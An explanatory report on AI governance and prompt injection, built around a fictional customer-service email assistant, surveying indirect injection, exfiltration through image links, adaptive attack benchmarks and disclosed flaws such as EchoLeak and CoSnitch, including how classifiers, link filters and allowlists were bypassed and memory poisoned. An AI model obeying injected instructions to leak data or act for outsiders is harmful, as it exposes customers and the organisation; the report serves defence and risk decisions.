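# Organisational AI governance and technical security against prompt injection

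## What are AI governance and prompt injection, and where do they meet?

AI governance is how an organisation decides who may approve, limit or stop its AI systems, under which rules and at what risk. Prompt injection is an attack in which a language model acts on an attacker's text as if it were an instruction. Governance is a matter of authority and prompt injection is a matter of software security, and different people usually handle them. They meet in an AI system's permissions. Someone has to decide what the system may read and do, and an attacker who takes control of it can use whatever that person allowed.

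The running example is a fictional company that gives its customer-service staff an email assistant. The assistant reads incoming mail, looks up customer records and can send replies. It is an AI agent, meaning a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. The company bought the model from a supplier and is the deployer, the organisation that puts it to use. As early as 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues) warned of attacks on personal assistants that can read email, access personal data and send messages.

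### Decision rights, rules and acceptable risk

Governance in this sense has three parts. Decision rights assign particular decisions to particular roles. For example, the head of customer service may approve the assistant, and the head of security may shut it off. Rules from law, contracts and the company's own policies bind whoever holds those rights. The third part is risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk the organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. A company that wants faster replies might accept an occasional clumsy answer but refuse any arrangement that could reveal one customer's address to another.

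All three ideas are older than the AI systems they now cover. In *Defining organizational AI governance*, Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) cite Weill and Ross, who described the governance of information technology (IT) as a "decision rights and accountability framework". They argue that the same approach carries over to AI. Risk appetite appears in guidance from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC, under which those who govern an organisation should ensure that IT decisions are based on its strategy, risk appetite, priorities and needs.

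Mäntymäki and colleagues define AI governance more broadly than the definition above, as "a system of rules, practices, processes, and technological tools" that keeps an organisation's use of AI in line with its strategy and values, the law, and the ethical principles it follows. Under their definition, a software filter is itself part of governance. The broader definition has some merit, since a rule that no tool enforces may change very little. But it makes it harder to describe a company that has a policy with no control behind it, or a control that nobody with authority chose. Both situations matter for security, so this report treats the decision and the tool that enforces it as separate things.

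Mäntymäki and colleagues also place AI governance inside corporate and IT governance, partly overlapping with data governance, and they want it to build on those structures and avoid duplicate processes. For example, the company using the email assistant presumably has someone who decides which employees may see customer records. The same person should decide the new question of whether software working for those employees gets the same access.

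Governance differs from the daily management of systems. The Open Group's *What Is Governance?* explains the difference using the example of a shop owner who hires a manager. The manager runs the shop, knows far more about it than the absent owner, and may have different interests, so the owner needs ways to direct and check the work. In a company, the board has the owner's role and the chief executive has the manager's. COBIT, a widely known IT framework, makes a similar distinction. According to a summary by the software company BMC, governance means evaluating, directing and monitoring, while management means planning, building, running and monitoring.

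Deciding whether the email assistant may open customer records is governance, while keeping it online, correcting its standing instructions and installing updates are management. The two are harder to separate in practice, because no board examines every mail tool. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Governance of IT for the organization* (2024) therefore includes delegation in its framework, alongside policy and accountability. A department head can make a governance decision if the board has delegated it, and the decision still counts as governance because it sets limits within which other people must work.

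### How a stranger's email reaches the model

Prompt injection is possible because of the sequence in which an AI assistant handles orders and documents. This sequence differs from the common picture, in which the assistant receives orders from its user and then looks at documents. In the email assistant, it runs roughly as follows.

1. The company's developers write standing instructions, the system prompt, which describe the assistant's job and the tools available to it.
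2. An employee types a request, such as to deal with the morning's messages.
3. The surrounding software fetches those messages.
4. The software joins the system prompt, the request and the messages into one long text, converts it into tokens (numbered fragments of words) and passes the whole sequence to the model.
5. The model continues the text, token by token. Part of what it produces may be a tool call, a passage in an agreed format that names a tool and fills in the details, for instance a customer's name to look up.
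6. Ordinary software picks out the tool call, runs the query and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there, perhaps with a second tool call that sends a reply.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the role tags developers use to mark whether each stretch of text comes from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model itself. System prompts are supposed to take priority over user messages, and the model should treat content from tools as information, never as instructions. But the tags sit in the same stream as the text they label, and models do not reliably respect them. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

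A stranger's email thus enters at the third step and is placed beside the company's own instructions. If the model treats a sentence in the email as a command, the system carries it out at the sixth step with the company's permissions. NIST says this loop, in which output becomes action and the result of the action becomes new input, lets an attacker hijack an agent.

The loop also offers a place to intervene. The model produces only text, and ordinary software executes the tool calls that query a database or send an email. That software can also refuse a call. A safeguard at this point can be a deterministic control, which applies the same rules every time, whatever the model outputs.

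### Who attacks, and whom the attack harms

The name came from a programmer's blog. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that a sentence submitted for translation could make GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, drop the translation and print something else. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that developers were building products in exactly this way, by joining fixed instructions to whatever a user typed, and proposed to call the attack prompt injection. (A Twitter user had already used the phrase that May, but Willison's post made it current.)

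Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. If a website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's entry into its own code, a visitor who enters code instead of a name gets that code executed. Database programmers solved this with queries that pass the visitor's entry separately. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison itself dangerous because it leads developers to expect the same kind of fix.

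In Willison's first examples, the attacker was the user, typing into the application. This is direct prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in 2023, after companies had begun to connect models to search engines and mailboxes. In an indirect attack, the attacker has no access to the system and plants text where the model will later read it. The team demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Attackers can plant the text in a public web page, an email or a code repository, and on a web page they can make it invisible to human readers. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV, and the recruiter's screening software treats it as an instruction to approve the candidate.

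The victim changes along with the attacker. Greshake and colleagues stressed that indirect attacks expose other users, who have done nothing wrong and may see nothing unusual. The attacker also needs less. In NIST's terms, a direct attack requires query access, the ability to put requests to the model, whereas an indirect one requires control over some resource that the model will read. Against the email assistant, that resource is a message, so the attacker needs only the customer-service address.

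A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its own safety rules, typically to get an answer that the supplier trained it to refuse. It need not involve anyone else's text. Willison (2025) has argued since March 2024, in the series of posts *Prompt injection*, that "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" should remain separate terms, because jailbreaking targets the model's safety features while prompt injection targets applications that other people have built on the model.

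| Attack | Who attacks | How the text arrives | Whom it mainly harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | As the user's own input | The organisation running the application |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider with no direct access | Inside an email, web page or document | The user, the organisation, and people whose data it holds |
| Jailbreak | The user | As the user's own input | The supplier, and anyone against whom the user turns the answer |

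Writers draw these boundaries in different places. NIST classifies jailbreaking as a direct attack. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged source. Willison acknowledges that jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, since many applications put their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them.

The distinction matters to a company buying protection. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may stop an elaborate attempt to extract dangerous recipes but miss a plainly worded request to forward the latest sales figures. The second request contains nothing offensive or forbidden in itself. It is an attack because it came from an outsider, and only the company can decide whether an outsider may ask for sales figures.

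### Data exfiltration and the lethal trifecta

Data exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of an organisation, is one possible result of an injection attack. It also happens without AI, such as when someone steals a password or an employee takes a spreadsheet. Greshake and colleagues list other results of injection, including fraud, false summaries, loss of service, and messages that spread themselves from one mail assistant to the next like a computer worm.

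*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) is the best-known account of when an injection can lead to exfiltration. Willison argues that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Even loading an image from a web address counts as external communication, because it can pass information to whoever owns the address, and so does a link that a user clicks. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such a flaw from April 2023 onwards. Suppliers fixed nearly all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave.

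Suppliers can protect a product they designed as a whole. Willison argues that once a customer combines tools from different sources, no supplier can protect the result, because tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. The customer chooses what to combine, often without anyone thinking of it as a security decision.

The email assistant has all three properties by design. Removing its access to customer records would prevent this kind of theft but make the assistant nearly useless. Removing untrusted content is hardly possible, because the mailbox exists to receive messages from strangers. The company can restrict replies to the address a message came from, which keeps data from third parties but not from the sender. An attacker could write in, get the model to look up another customer, and receive that customer's details in the reply. The company therefore also has to limit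 which records the assistant may open while it handles a given message.

The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledges. If an injected email makes the assistant change a customer's delivery address, no data leaves the company, but it can still lose a parcel. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is meant to cover such cases. Its first two properties are untrusted input and access to sensitive systems or data, and its third is widened to include changing anything as well as communicating. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three in one session should not run unsupervised. Willison welcomed the rule but objected that untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" was meant broadly, so an agent without access to them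 could change only things that don't affect its user's security. On either reading, the email assistant has all three properties and should not run unsupervised.

### What the company settled before the attack

By the time a hostile message arrives, most of what determines the damage is already in place. Someone at the company, or someone at the supplier whose default settings nobody changed, has answered these questions:

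- Which records may the assistant open: every customer's, or only those of the customer whose message it is answering? Do they include payment details?
- Whose mail may it process: anyone's, or only mail from addresses in the customer database? Does it read attachments and linked pages too?
- Which actions may it take: draft a reply, send one, write to a new address, change a record, delete a message?
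- Who may switch it off, and who is the risk owner, the person with authority to accept a risk and the duty to answer for it?

Only technical controls are fast enough to act during the attack. Some lower the chance that the model will follow injected instructions, either by marking the email as outside material or by scanning it for signs of an injection. Others act on the tool call. The database can reject a query for a record unconnected with the sender, and the mail server can hold a message to an unknown address or strip out links. David C expects that an attacker will often need several tries to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls in the logs may give early warning.

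Each of these controls depends on one of the earlier answers. The database cannot reject a query for the wrong record until someone has decided which records are allowed, and an overnight alert achieves little if nobody on duty has authority to stop the assistant. David C relays a simple rule for deciding access, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. This is a strict form of least privilege, the principle that a user or agent gets only the access its task needs. Under this rule, the assistant could look up an order for the customer who placed it and nothing else, provided the company can tell who is really writing. The assistant would also be unable to do some legitimate work, such as handling a complaint that involves two customers' accounts, and the company would have to decide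 whether the protection is worth that loss.

Some risk remains even then. An injected message might still lead the assistant to promise its sender a refund that the company does not owe. David C says that risk owners should know about this residual risk, the risk left after controls are applied, and that a system which cannot tolerate it may be a poor use for a language model. The company can then accept the risk, remove the assistant's ability to send messages, or leave the assistant switched off.

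## Can technical defences remove the risk?

Technical defences have not removed the risk of prompt injection, although suppliers reduced it sharply during 2026. The strongest models now resist nearly all ready-made attacks. They still fail against researchers who can revise an attack after each attempt, though how often depends heavily on the test's design. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has argued that a complete fix may not be possible.

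### Why databases got a fix and models have not

Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by sending the visitor's entry separately from the command, so the database engine cannot interpret the entry as a command, whatever it contains. In a December 2025 article for the NCSC, David C notes that defences against other old attacks also separate data from instructions. For example, a feature of ARM processors tags memory with its purpose and enforces the separation. Even a complete fix took a long time to spread. SQL injection dates from the 1990s but peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves.

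A language model receives the company's instructions and a stranger's email in the same stream of text. Developers can label the email or train the model to treat it as untrusted. In David C's view, all such methods try to add a distinction between "instruction" and "data" to a technology that does not make one.

David C therefore proposes comparing prompt injection to a confused deputy instead. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. In the textbook case, the users of a shared computer can run a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler may write to the computer's billing file, but the users may not. When a user asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, the compiler overwrites the bills. The fix is to check the user's permission to write to that file as well as the compiler's.

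The email assistant resembles the compiler because it can open customer records that an email's sender cannot. But the repair is harder to apply to the assistant. The compiler's request came from one identifiable user, while the assistant's tool calls result from text written by the developers, an employee and several strangers, with no record of whose words produced each call. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, because there may never be a cure.

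### A permanent limit or a description of present models?

David C alternates between describing current models and predicting what will be true of all future ones. The article states that "current" models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated, and at one point that the risk "can't be mitigated". The claim about current models is well supported, but the prediction assumes that every future model will also take in instructions and outside content as one undifferentiated sequence. The argument does not rule out the possibility that a developer could build a model with separate inputs for the two.

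Separate inputs would probably not remove the risk, because an assistant has to act on what it reads. A database can store a surname without processing its meaning, but the email assistant is useful only if the content of a message changes what it does. If a customer writes to ask for delivery to a new address, the message is both information about the customer and a request that the company may want to fulfil. The same message from an impostor is an attack. A model cannot tell from the message alone who wrote it or what the company allows that person to request. Part of the problem would therefore remain after a change of architecture, but that part is a question of authorisation, and ordinary software can handle much of it.

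A parameterised query guarantees a database protection even against entries that nobody has thought of yet. For now, models have no equivalent guarantee. Training and detection can only reduce the rate at which attacks succeed, and that rate is measured on known attacks. It can become very low, which may be enough for many uses, but it is a poor guide to how a model will handle a new type of attack. David C therefore tells buyers to beware of products claimed to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who understand how their product reduces it.

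### Training, marking and detection

Developers can train the model itself to resist prompt injection. They build practice tasks in which a web page or tool result contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, then reward the model for completing the request and ignoring the planted instruction. Over many examples, the model learns to rank instructions by source.

The difficulty is finding enough good attacks to train on. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training a model to attack the company's other models through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by training against each other. Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers trained by trial and error tend to produce rather similar attacks. Self-play may therefore leave a model less prepared for other kinds of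 attack.

Marking changes the model's input rather than the model itself. The software puts each email in tags or alters its text recognisably, and the system prompt states that marked text is information only. David C cites Microsoft research in which such techniques made injection harder. Marking takes little effort, but models do not reliably follow the marks, as Ye and colleagues found with role tags.

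A classifier is a separate model that reads incoming content and estimates how likely it is to contain an attack. If the likelihood is high, the software can drop the content or stop the task. A list of forbidden phrases is a cruder filter, and David C warns against relying on one because an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways. Trained classifiers do better, but they also raise false alarms.

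*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the AI search company Perplexity and Purdue University, tests how well detectors find prompt injections in web pages. The team collected pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and used them to build 32,187 test pages around real injections. It added 6,488 from an earlier collection. Each page has a matching version without the injection, so a detector cannot score well merely by learning which topics or layouts attackers favour.

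GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model overall, missed 3–4% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 14–15% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 20–23% of the attacks but raised false alarms on only 4–5% of clean pages. A small detector that the team trained on the paired pages missed 2–8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1–7% of clean pages, depending on the format in which it read them. If false alarm rates were the same for email, a company with 1,000 genuine messages a day would see about 140 to 150 of them held back by GPT-6 Astra, or between 14 and 74 by the small detector.

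A model may follow an injection that it can detect. Chen and colleagues had fifteen models classify pages and, separately, carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in the classification test. This supports using a separate classifier even when it detects attacks no better than the agent does, because ordinary software can enforce the classifier's verdict.

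### The case that the problem is shrinking

The strongest case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the company released in July. One of its tests is a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several model developers. Participants in a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote injections for 28 scenarios, aiming to cause irreversible harm such as data theft or an unintended payment. The benchmark uses 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they worked across several models.

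An attacker drawing on this set had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 in a single attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt figure for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was 5.5%. Anthropic ran the Claude models in this test without additional safeguards, so the improvement came from the model itself.

The browser results were better. Anthropic prepared 129 environments in which the agent was certain to see an attack, and the attacker had ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, and with the model's extended reasoning switched on, attacks succeeded at least once in 11 of the environments. No attack succeeded when Anthropic turned on auto mode, which uses probes to inspect incoming content for injected instructions and a classifier to block dangerous tool calls. The Decoder gave its article the optimistic title *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, but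 also noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

The safeguards are probably the main reason for the zero. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model from the same company, was successfully attacked in 71 of the 129 environments without them and in none with auto mode on. For Opus 4.8, the number fell from 81 to one. A company that builds its own assistant on a model without safeguards should therefore expect results closer to the higher figures, unless it adds comparable protections.

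Newer models have continued the trend on some tests. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks reused from Gray Swan's public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Fixed attacks like those researchers used in 2024 had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. The only adaptive attack tool that outsiders can freely download and run succeeded in just 2 of 80 scenarios when Kurakin and colleagues tried it on Gemini 3.6 Flash, which is older and weaker than Gemini 4.

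Other tests are less encouraging. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, places attacks inside long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and models them on attack chains that the company's staff have discovered. Within five attempts, attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, and 10.0% against both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that attacks work, and the margins of error are wide, at about four percentage points for the Claude models. Even so, the success rate against Opus 5 was five times that on the Gray Swan benchmark, which allowed three times as many attempts.

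### What happens when the attacker can revise

Defences that looked strong have later failed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues took twelve defences that had performed well against fixed attacks and attacked each one adaptively, revising their attempts in response to the defence. Attack success rates rose from nearly zero to over 90%, as Kurakin and colleagues recount. Those defences were for the models of 2025, so the result does not establish how current models perform. It did change how researchers test models, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

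Chen and colleagues ran an adaptive test on 1,024 tasks from their collection. Each attack started with an injection that had appeared on a real page or in the earlier collection. The team ran the agent in an isolated environment and used a fixed check to determine whether the attacker had achieved their goal. If the attack failed, one model reviewed the record to find out why, another rewrote the injection, and the agent restarted from the same point. The attacker had up to 64 attempts per task.

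The original injections succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of tasks across seven target models. After the team revised them, the success rate was 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% for the other five. On 284 tasks, more than a quarter of the total, the attacker eventually succeeded against all seven models, though with attacks revised separately for each one. The models evidently share weaknesses, so switching to another supplier after an attack has worked would probably give a company little protection.

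Kurakin and colleagues built a stronger attacker. It used sixteen AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and a ranking of their best attempts, and it could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. The 100 scenarios were artificial. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the injection is meant to make the model enter health readings in an unrelated tool. The researchers switched off the defences outside the model. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, resisted the first 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10% of scenarios, and three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, resisted in 1% each.

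The researchers in this study deliberately gave the attacker mostly harmless goals. A model may refuse to delete someone's files because deletion looks dangerous, without having recognised that the request came from an outsider. A harmless goal gives the model no such reason to refuse, so it tests only whether the model takes into account who gave the instruction. This could exaggerate the practical danger, since a model that enters a pointless health reading might still refuse to steal data. Kurakin and colleagues answer that an attacker can assemble harm from innocent-looking steps. The email assistant gives their view some support, because its most ordinary actions are looking up a customer and sending a reply.

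The attacker's ability mattered as much as the number of attempts. The 66% and 87% figures come from tests in which Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and target. Weaker Gemini models almost never broke Argon within 150 attempts, and the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 broke it in about 3% of scenarios. An outsider's success rate today is probably closer to 3%, since the researchers ran the attacking Argon without its usual safety filters. The defender's advantage may shrink as open-weight models improve.

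Defences around the model have also failed under adaptive attack. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that examine pages, guards that check each proposed action, and warnings in the agent's instructions. Their attacker knew how the defence worked and had ten rounds to revise a misleading pop-up. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both across ten defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and across eleven for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful step, such as entering a password, before any alarm. The pop-ups contained ordinary-looking requests to sign in or verify something, so the result partly reflects a kind of deception that also works on people.

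### Why the figures differ so much

Success rates of 0%, 2%, 34% and 95% can all be correct because each test measured something different. The table sets out four of the tests.

| Test | Attacker | Goal | Safeguards around the model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Anthropic | Fixed set of attacks, 15 attempts | Irreversible harm | Off | Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Browser test by Anthropic | Attacks by professional testers, 10 attempts per scenario | Attacker's goal in the browser | On | Opus 5: 0 of 129 scenarios |
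| Adaptive test by Chen and colleagues | Revises after each failure, up to 64 attempts | A changed answer or a changed state | None added | 30.66–95.41% of tasks |
| Agent swarm by Kurakin and colleagues | Sixteen cooperating agents, up to 320 attempts | An unrelated, often harmless tool call | Off | Gemini 4 Argon: 34% of scenarios |

One reason for the gap is feedback from the target. Chen and colleagues let their attacker practise on the model it was attacking. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attacker picks from attacks that people wrote earlier against other models. Anthropic's coding test uses an adaptive attacker, but that attacker practised on older models before the company used it against Opus 5. With 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, it succeeded in 13 without safeguards and 4 with probes.

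Measured success rates also depend on what counts as a successful attack. Chen and colleagues separated attacks that only alter the agent's answer from those that make it change something, such as a file or a message. Against Sonnet 5, the first kind succeeded in 40.57% of cases and the second in 7.90%. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 9 of 129 environments (7.0%). The similarity between the 7.90% and 7.0% figures suggests that much of the apparent conflict between the two tests comes from counting altered answers as successes, though it may be a coincidence because the tests used different pages and numbers of attempts.

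Kurakin and colleagues' study found an even sharper contrast between two experiments with the same attacking model and target. In the first, GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in artificial scenarios and succeeded in about 89% of them within 150 attempts. In the second, the target had its outside defences on, the goals were openly malicious, and the attacker had only 25 attempts. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, or 7.5%. Because the experiments differ in several ways, it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed.

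Neither figures from fixed sets of attacks nor those from adaptive tests give the probability that a particular company will suffer a breach. A fixed set roughly represents an outsider who plants the same text in many places and waits for any agent to read it. Anthropic notes that a single injection on a public page can compromise every susceptible agent that processes it. An adaptive test represents someone who has chosen a target and is willing to put effort into attacking it.

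Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, because a real attacker usually does not know the target's set-up and risks detection with each attempt. This argument is reasonable for many products but weaker for the email assistant, which replies to people who write to it and so gives an attacker some of the feedback that the researchers' attackers had. An attacker could also develop the attack on a different agent first. Zhang and colleagues found that pages refined against one agent worked on others without further changes.

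Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that a firm hired by Anthropic tested the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by running 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that product, which succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of attempts. The attack gave the model no harmful instruction, so a detector that searches for such instructions would have had little to find.

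### How defences against jailbreaks compare

With jailbreaks, the supplier can decide in advance what to prevent. A request for help with a chemical weapon, for example, is unacceptable from almost any user, so suppliers can place strict filters around a few topics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a weaker model answers queries on some topics in place of Fable 5. These safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests.

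Jailbreak success rates vary widely between models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single jailbreak attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4% chance of success for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on a range of models, and 2.8% succeeded.

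The research organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak a model reliably. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the company has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

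Jailbreak defences thus show the same pattern, in which single attempts rarely succeed but persistent attackers sometimes do. When a company uses an email assistant, the supplier is mostly responsible for these defences, and good scores against jailbreaks are weak evidence of protection against prompt injection.

### What is left to accept or refuse

No check on tool calls would catch an injected message that only distorts the email assistant's summary, for example by making a doubtful refund claim look approved to the employee reading it. In Chen and colleagues' test, attacks of this type were the more successful ones against every model. The company has to decide whether employees may act on a summary without opening the message. It could reasonably allow this for questions about opening hours and forbid it for refunds.

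Someone must also choose how strict the detector should be. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also holds back more messages from genuine customers, and a company cannot tell from the published error rates which mistake is worse for its business. A company that receives few messages might have an employee read everything the detector flags. One that receives thousands a day may have to let some suspicious messages through or leave some customers waiting.

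The most important decision is what a successful injection could reach. If the assistant can open the whole customer database and write to any address, a 2% chance that an injection succeeds within 15 attempts is probably too high, because a stranger can send 15 emails in a few minutes. If the assistant can only see the sender's own orders and prepare drafts, the same chance may be acceptable.

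## What have actual attacks shown about where the failure lay?

In most of the cases below, a filter or a check in ordinary software failed, and earlier decisions about access determined how much an attacker could take. Nearly all were demonstrations by security researchers, who told the product's supplier before publishing their findings. Criminals have also planted injections on public web pages, but the company that found two such campaigns in July 2026 did not identify a victim.

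Several of the flaws have a CVE number, which identifies their entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. An entry usually includes a severity score from 0 to 10. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, may add to it a note on whether it knows of anyone exploiting the flaw.

### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, can read the emails and files that the employee using it can open. In January 2025, Aim Security found that an outsider could extract some of this material by sending the employee a single email. The flaw became known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

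*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email looked like an ordinary business message, and nothing happened when it arrived. When the employee later asked Copilot about the company's work, Copilot retrieved the email and internal documents, then followed the email's instructions. It put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

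Three safeguards failed. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed the email. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognise one way of writing them. The last safeguard, a list of approved sites from which images could load, should have blocked the attacker's server, but it included a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request. The link filter and the list were both deterministic controls that followed their rules correctly but failed because those rules had gaps.

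Two earlier decisions determined how much harm the attack could do. Microsoft let Copilot process strangers' mail in the same context as internal documents, so a stranger's instructions could reach those documents. Each customer had also decided which files its employees could open, perhaps long before it bought Copilot, and Copilot inherited that access. An employee with access to the whole shared drive therefore exposed far more than one with access to a single project. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside and internal content, though they acknowledge that Copilot might then ignore some relevant information.

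Aim Security reported the flaw in January, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June. The CVE record, as reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), includes an entry from CISA that reads "Exploitation: none". CISA made that entry three days after publication, so it is weak evidence about anything discovered later.

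The same record lists severity scores for the flaw of 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores reflect an easy attack that requires no privileges and exposes confidential data. Microsoft's is higher because it also includes effects beyond the vulnerable component and a limited ability to alter data. Neither score depends on what a particular customer had stored where Copilot could access it.

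Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI system in commercial use, but they report no sign that anyone had used the attack against a customer. Their claim that it was the first is doubtful. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and another example of the lethal trifecta.

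Researchers soon found a similar flaw, called ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that can search a user's Gmail as well as the web. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers and network might have seen nothing. A lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence that attacks like this had none.

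### Copilot and Grok in the summer of 2026

Microsoft had to repair its enterprise assistant, Copilot, again a year after EchoLeak. The data-security company Varonis found a flaw, which it named SearchLeak, that let an attacker extract a user's emails, calendar entries and files if the user clicked a crafted link. According to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*, Microsoft applied a fix in early June 2026, before Varonis published on 15 June. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports another disagreement over severity, with Varonis calling the flaw critical and Microsoft scoring it 6.5, or medium, partly because the victim had to click. The EchoLeak repair had closed one route for taking data out of Copilot but left its broad access and at least one other route in place.

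In August Varonis disclosed a third Copilot flaw of the year, in Copilot Personal, the consumer version, which users can connect to Gmail, Google Drive, a calendar and Microsoft's OneDrive. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how opening a link could immediately make Copilot carry out an attacker's request. Copilot could then search the connected accounts and send out what it found by fetching a web address. In one test it retrieved an email containing a password. The missing control was a check that the user had made the request.

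A web page could also plant instructions in Copilot's memory, which stores information about the user between conversations. Those instructions remained after a password change, the usual response to a stolen account.

The accounts the user had connected determined how much harm the attack could do. Varonis points out that Gmail worked as intended, because the user had authorised Copilot to read the mail. It advises organisations to remove connections they do not need and to review Copilot's access as they would review an employee's broad access to data. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. The CVE entry, reproduced in Lutra Security's *Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), has a score of 8.8. Varonis had seen no evidence of exploitation.

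Sources disagreed about which product was affected. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) and SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) both named Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product. Microsoft's (2026) advisory lists "Copilot Web", which fits Varonis's account better, and the United Nations University states that the attack did not affect the enterprise version. A company that relied on the news reports could have investigated its official assistant and overlooked employees who had connected work accounts to a personal one.

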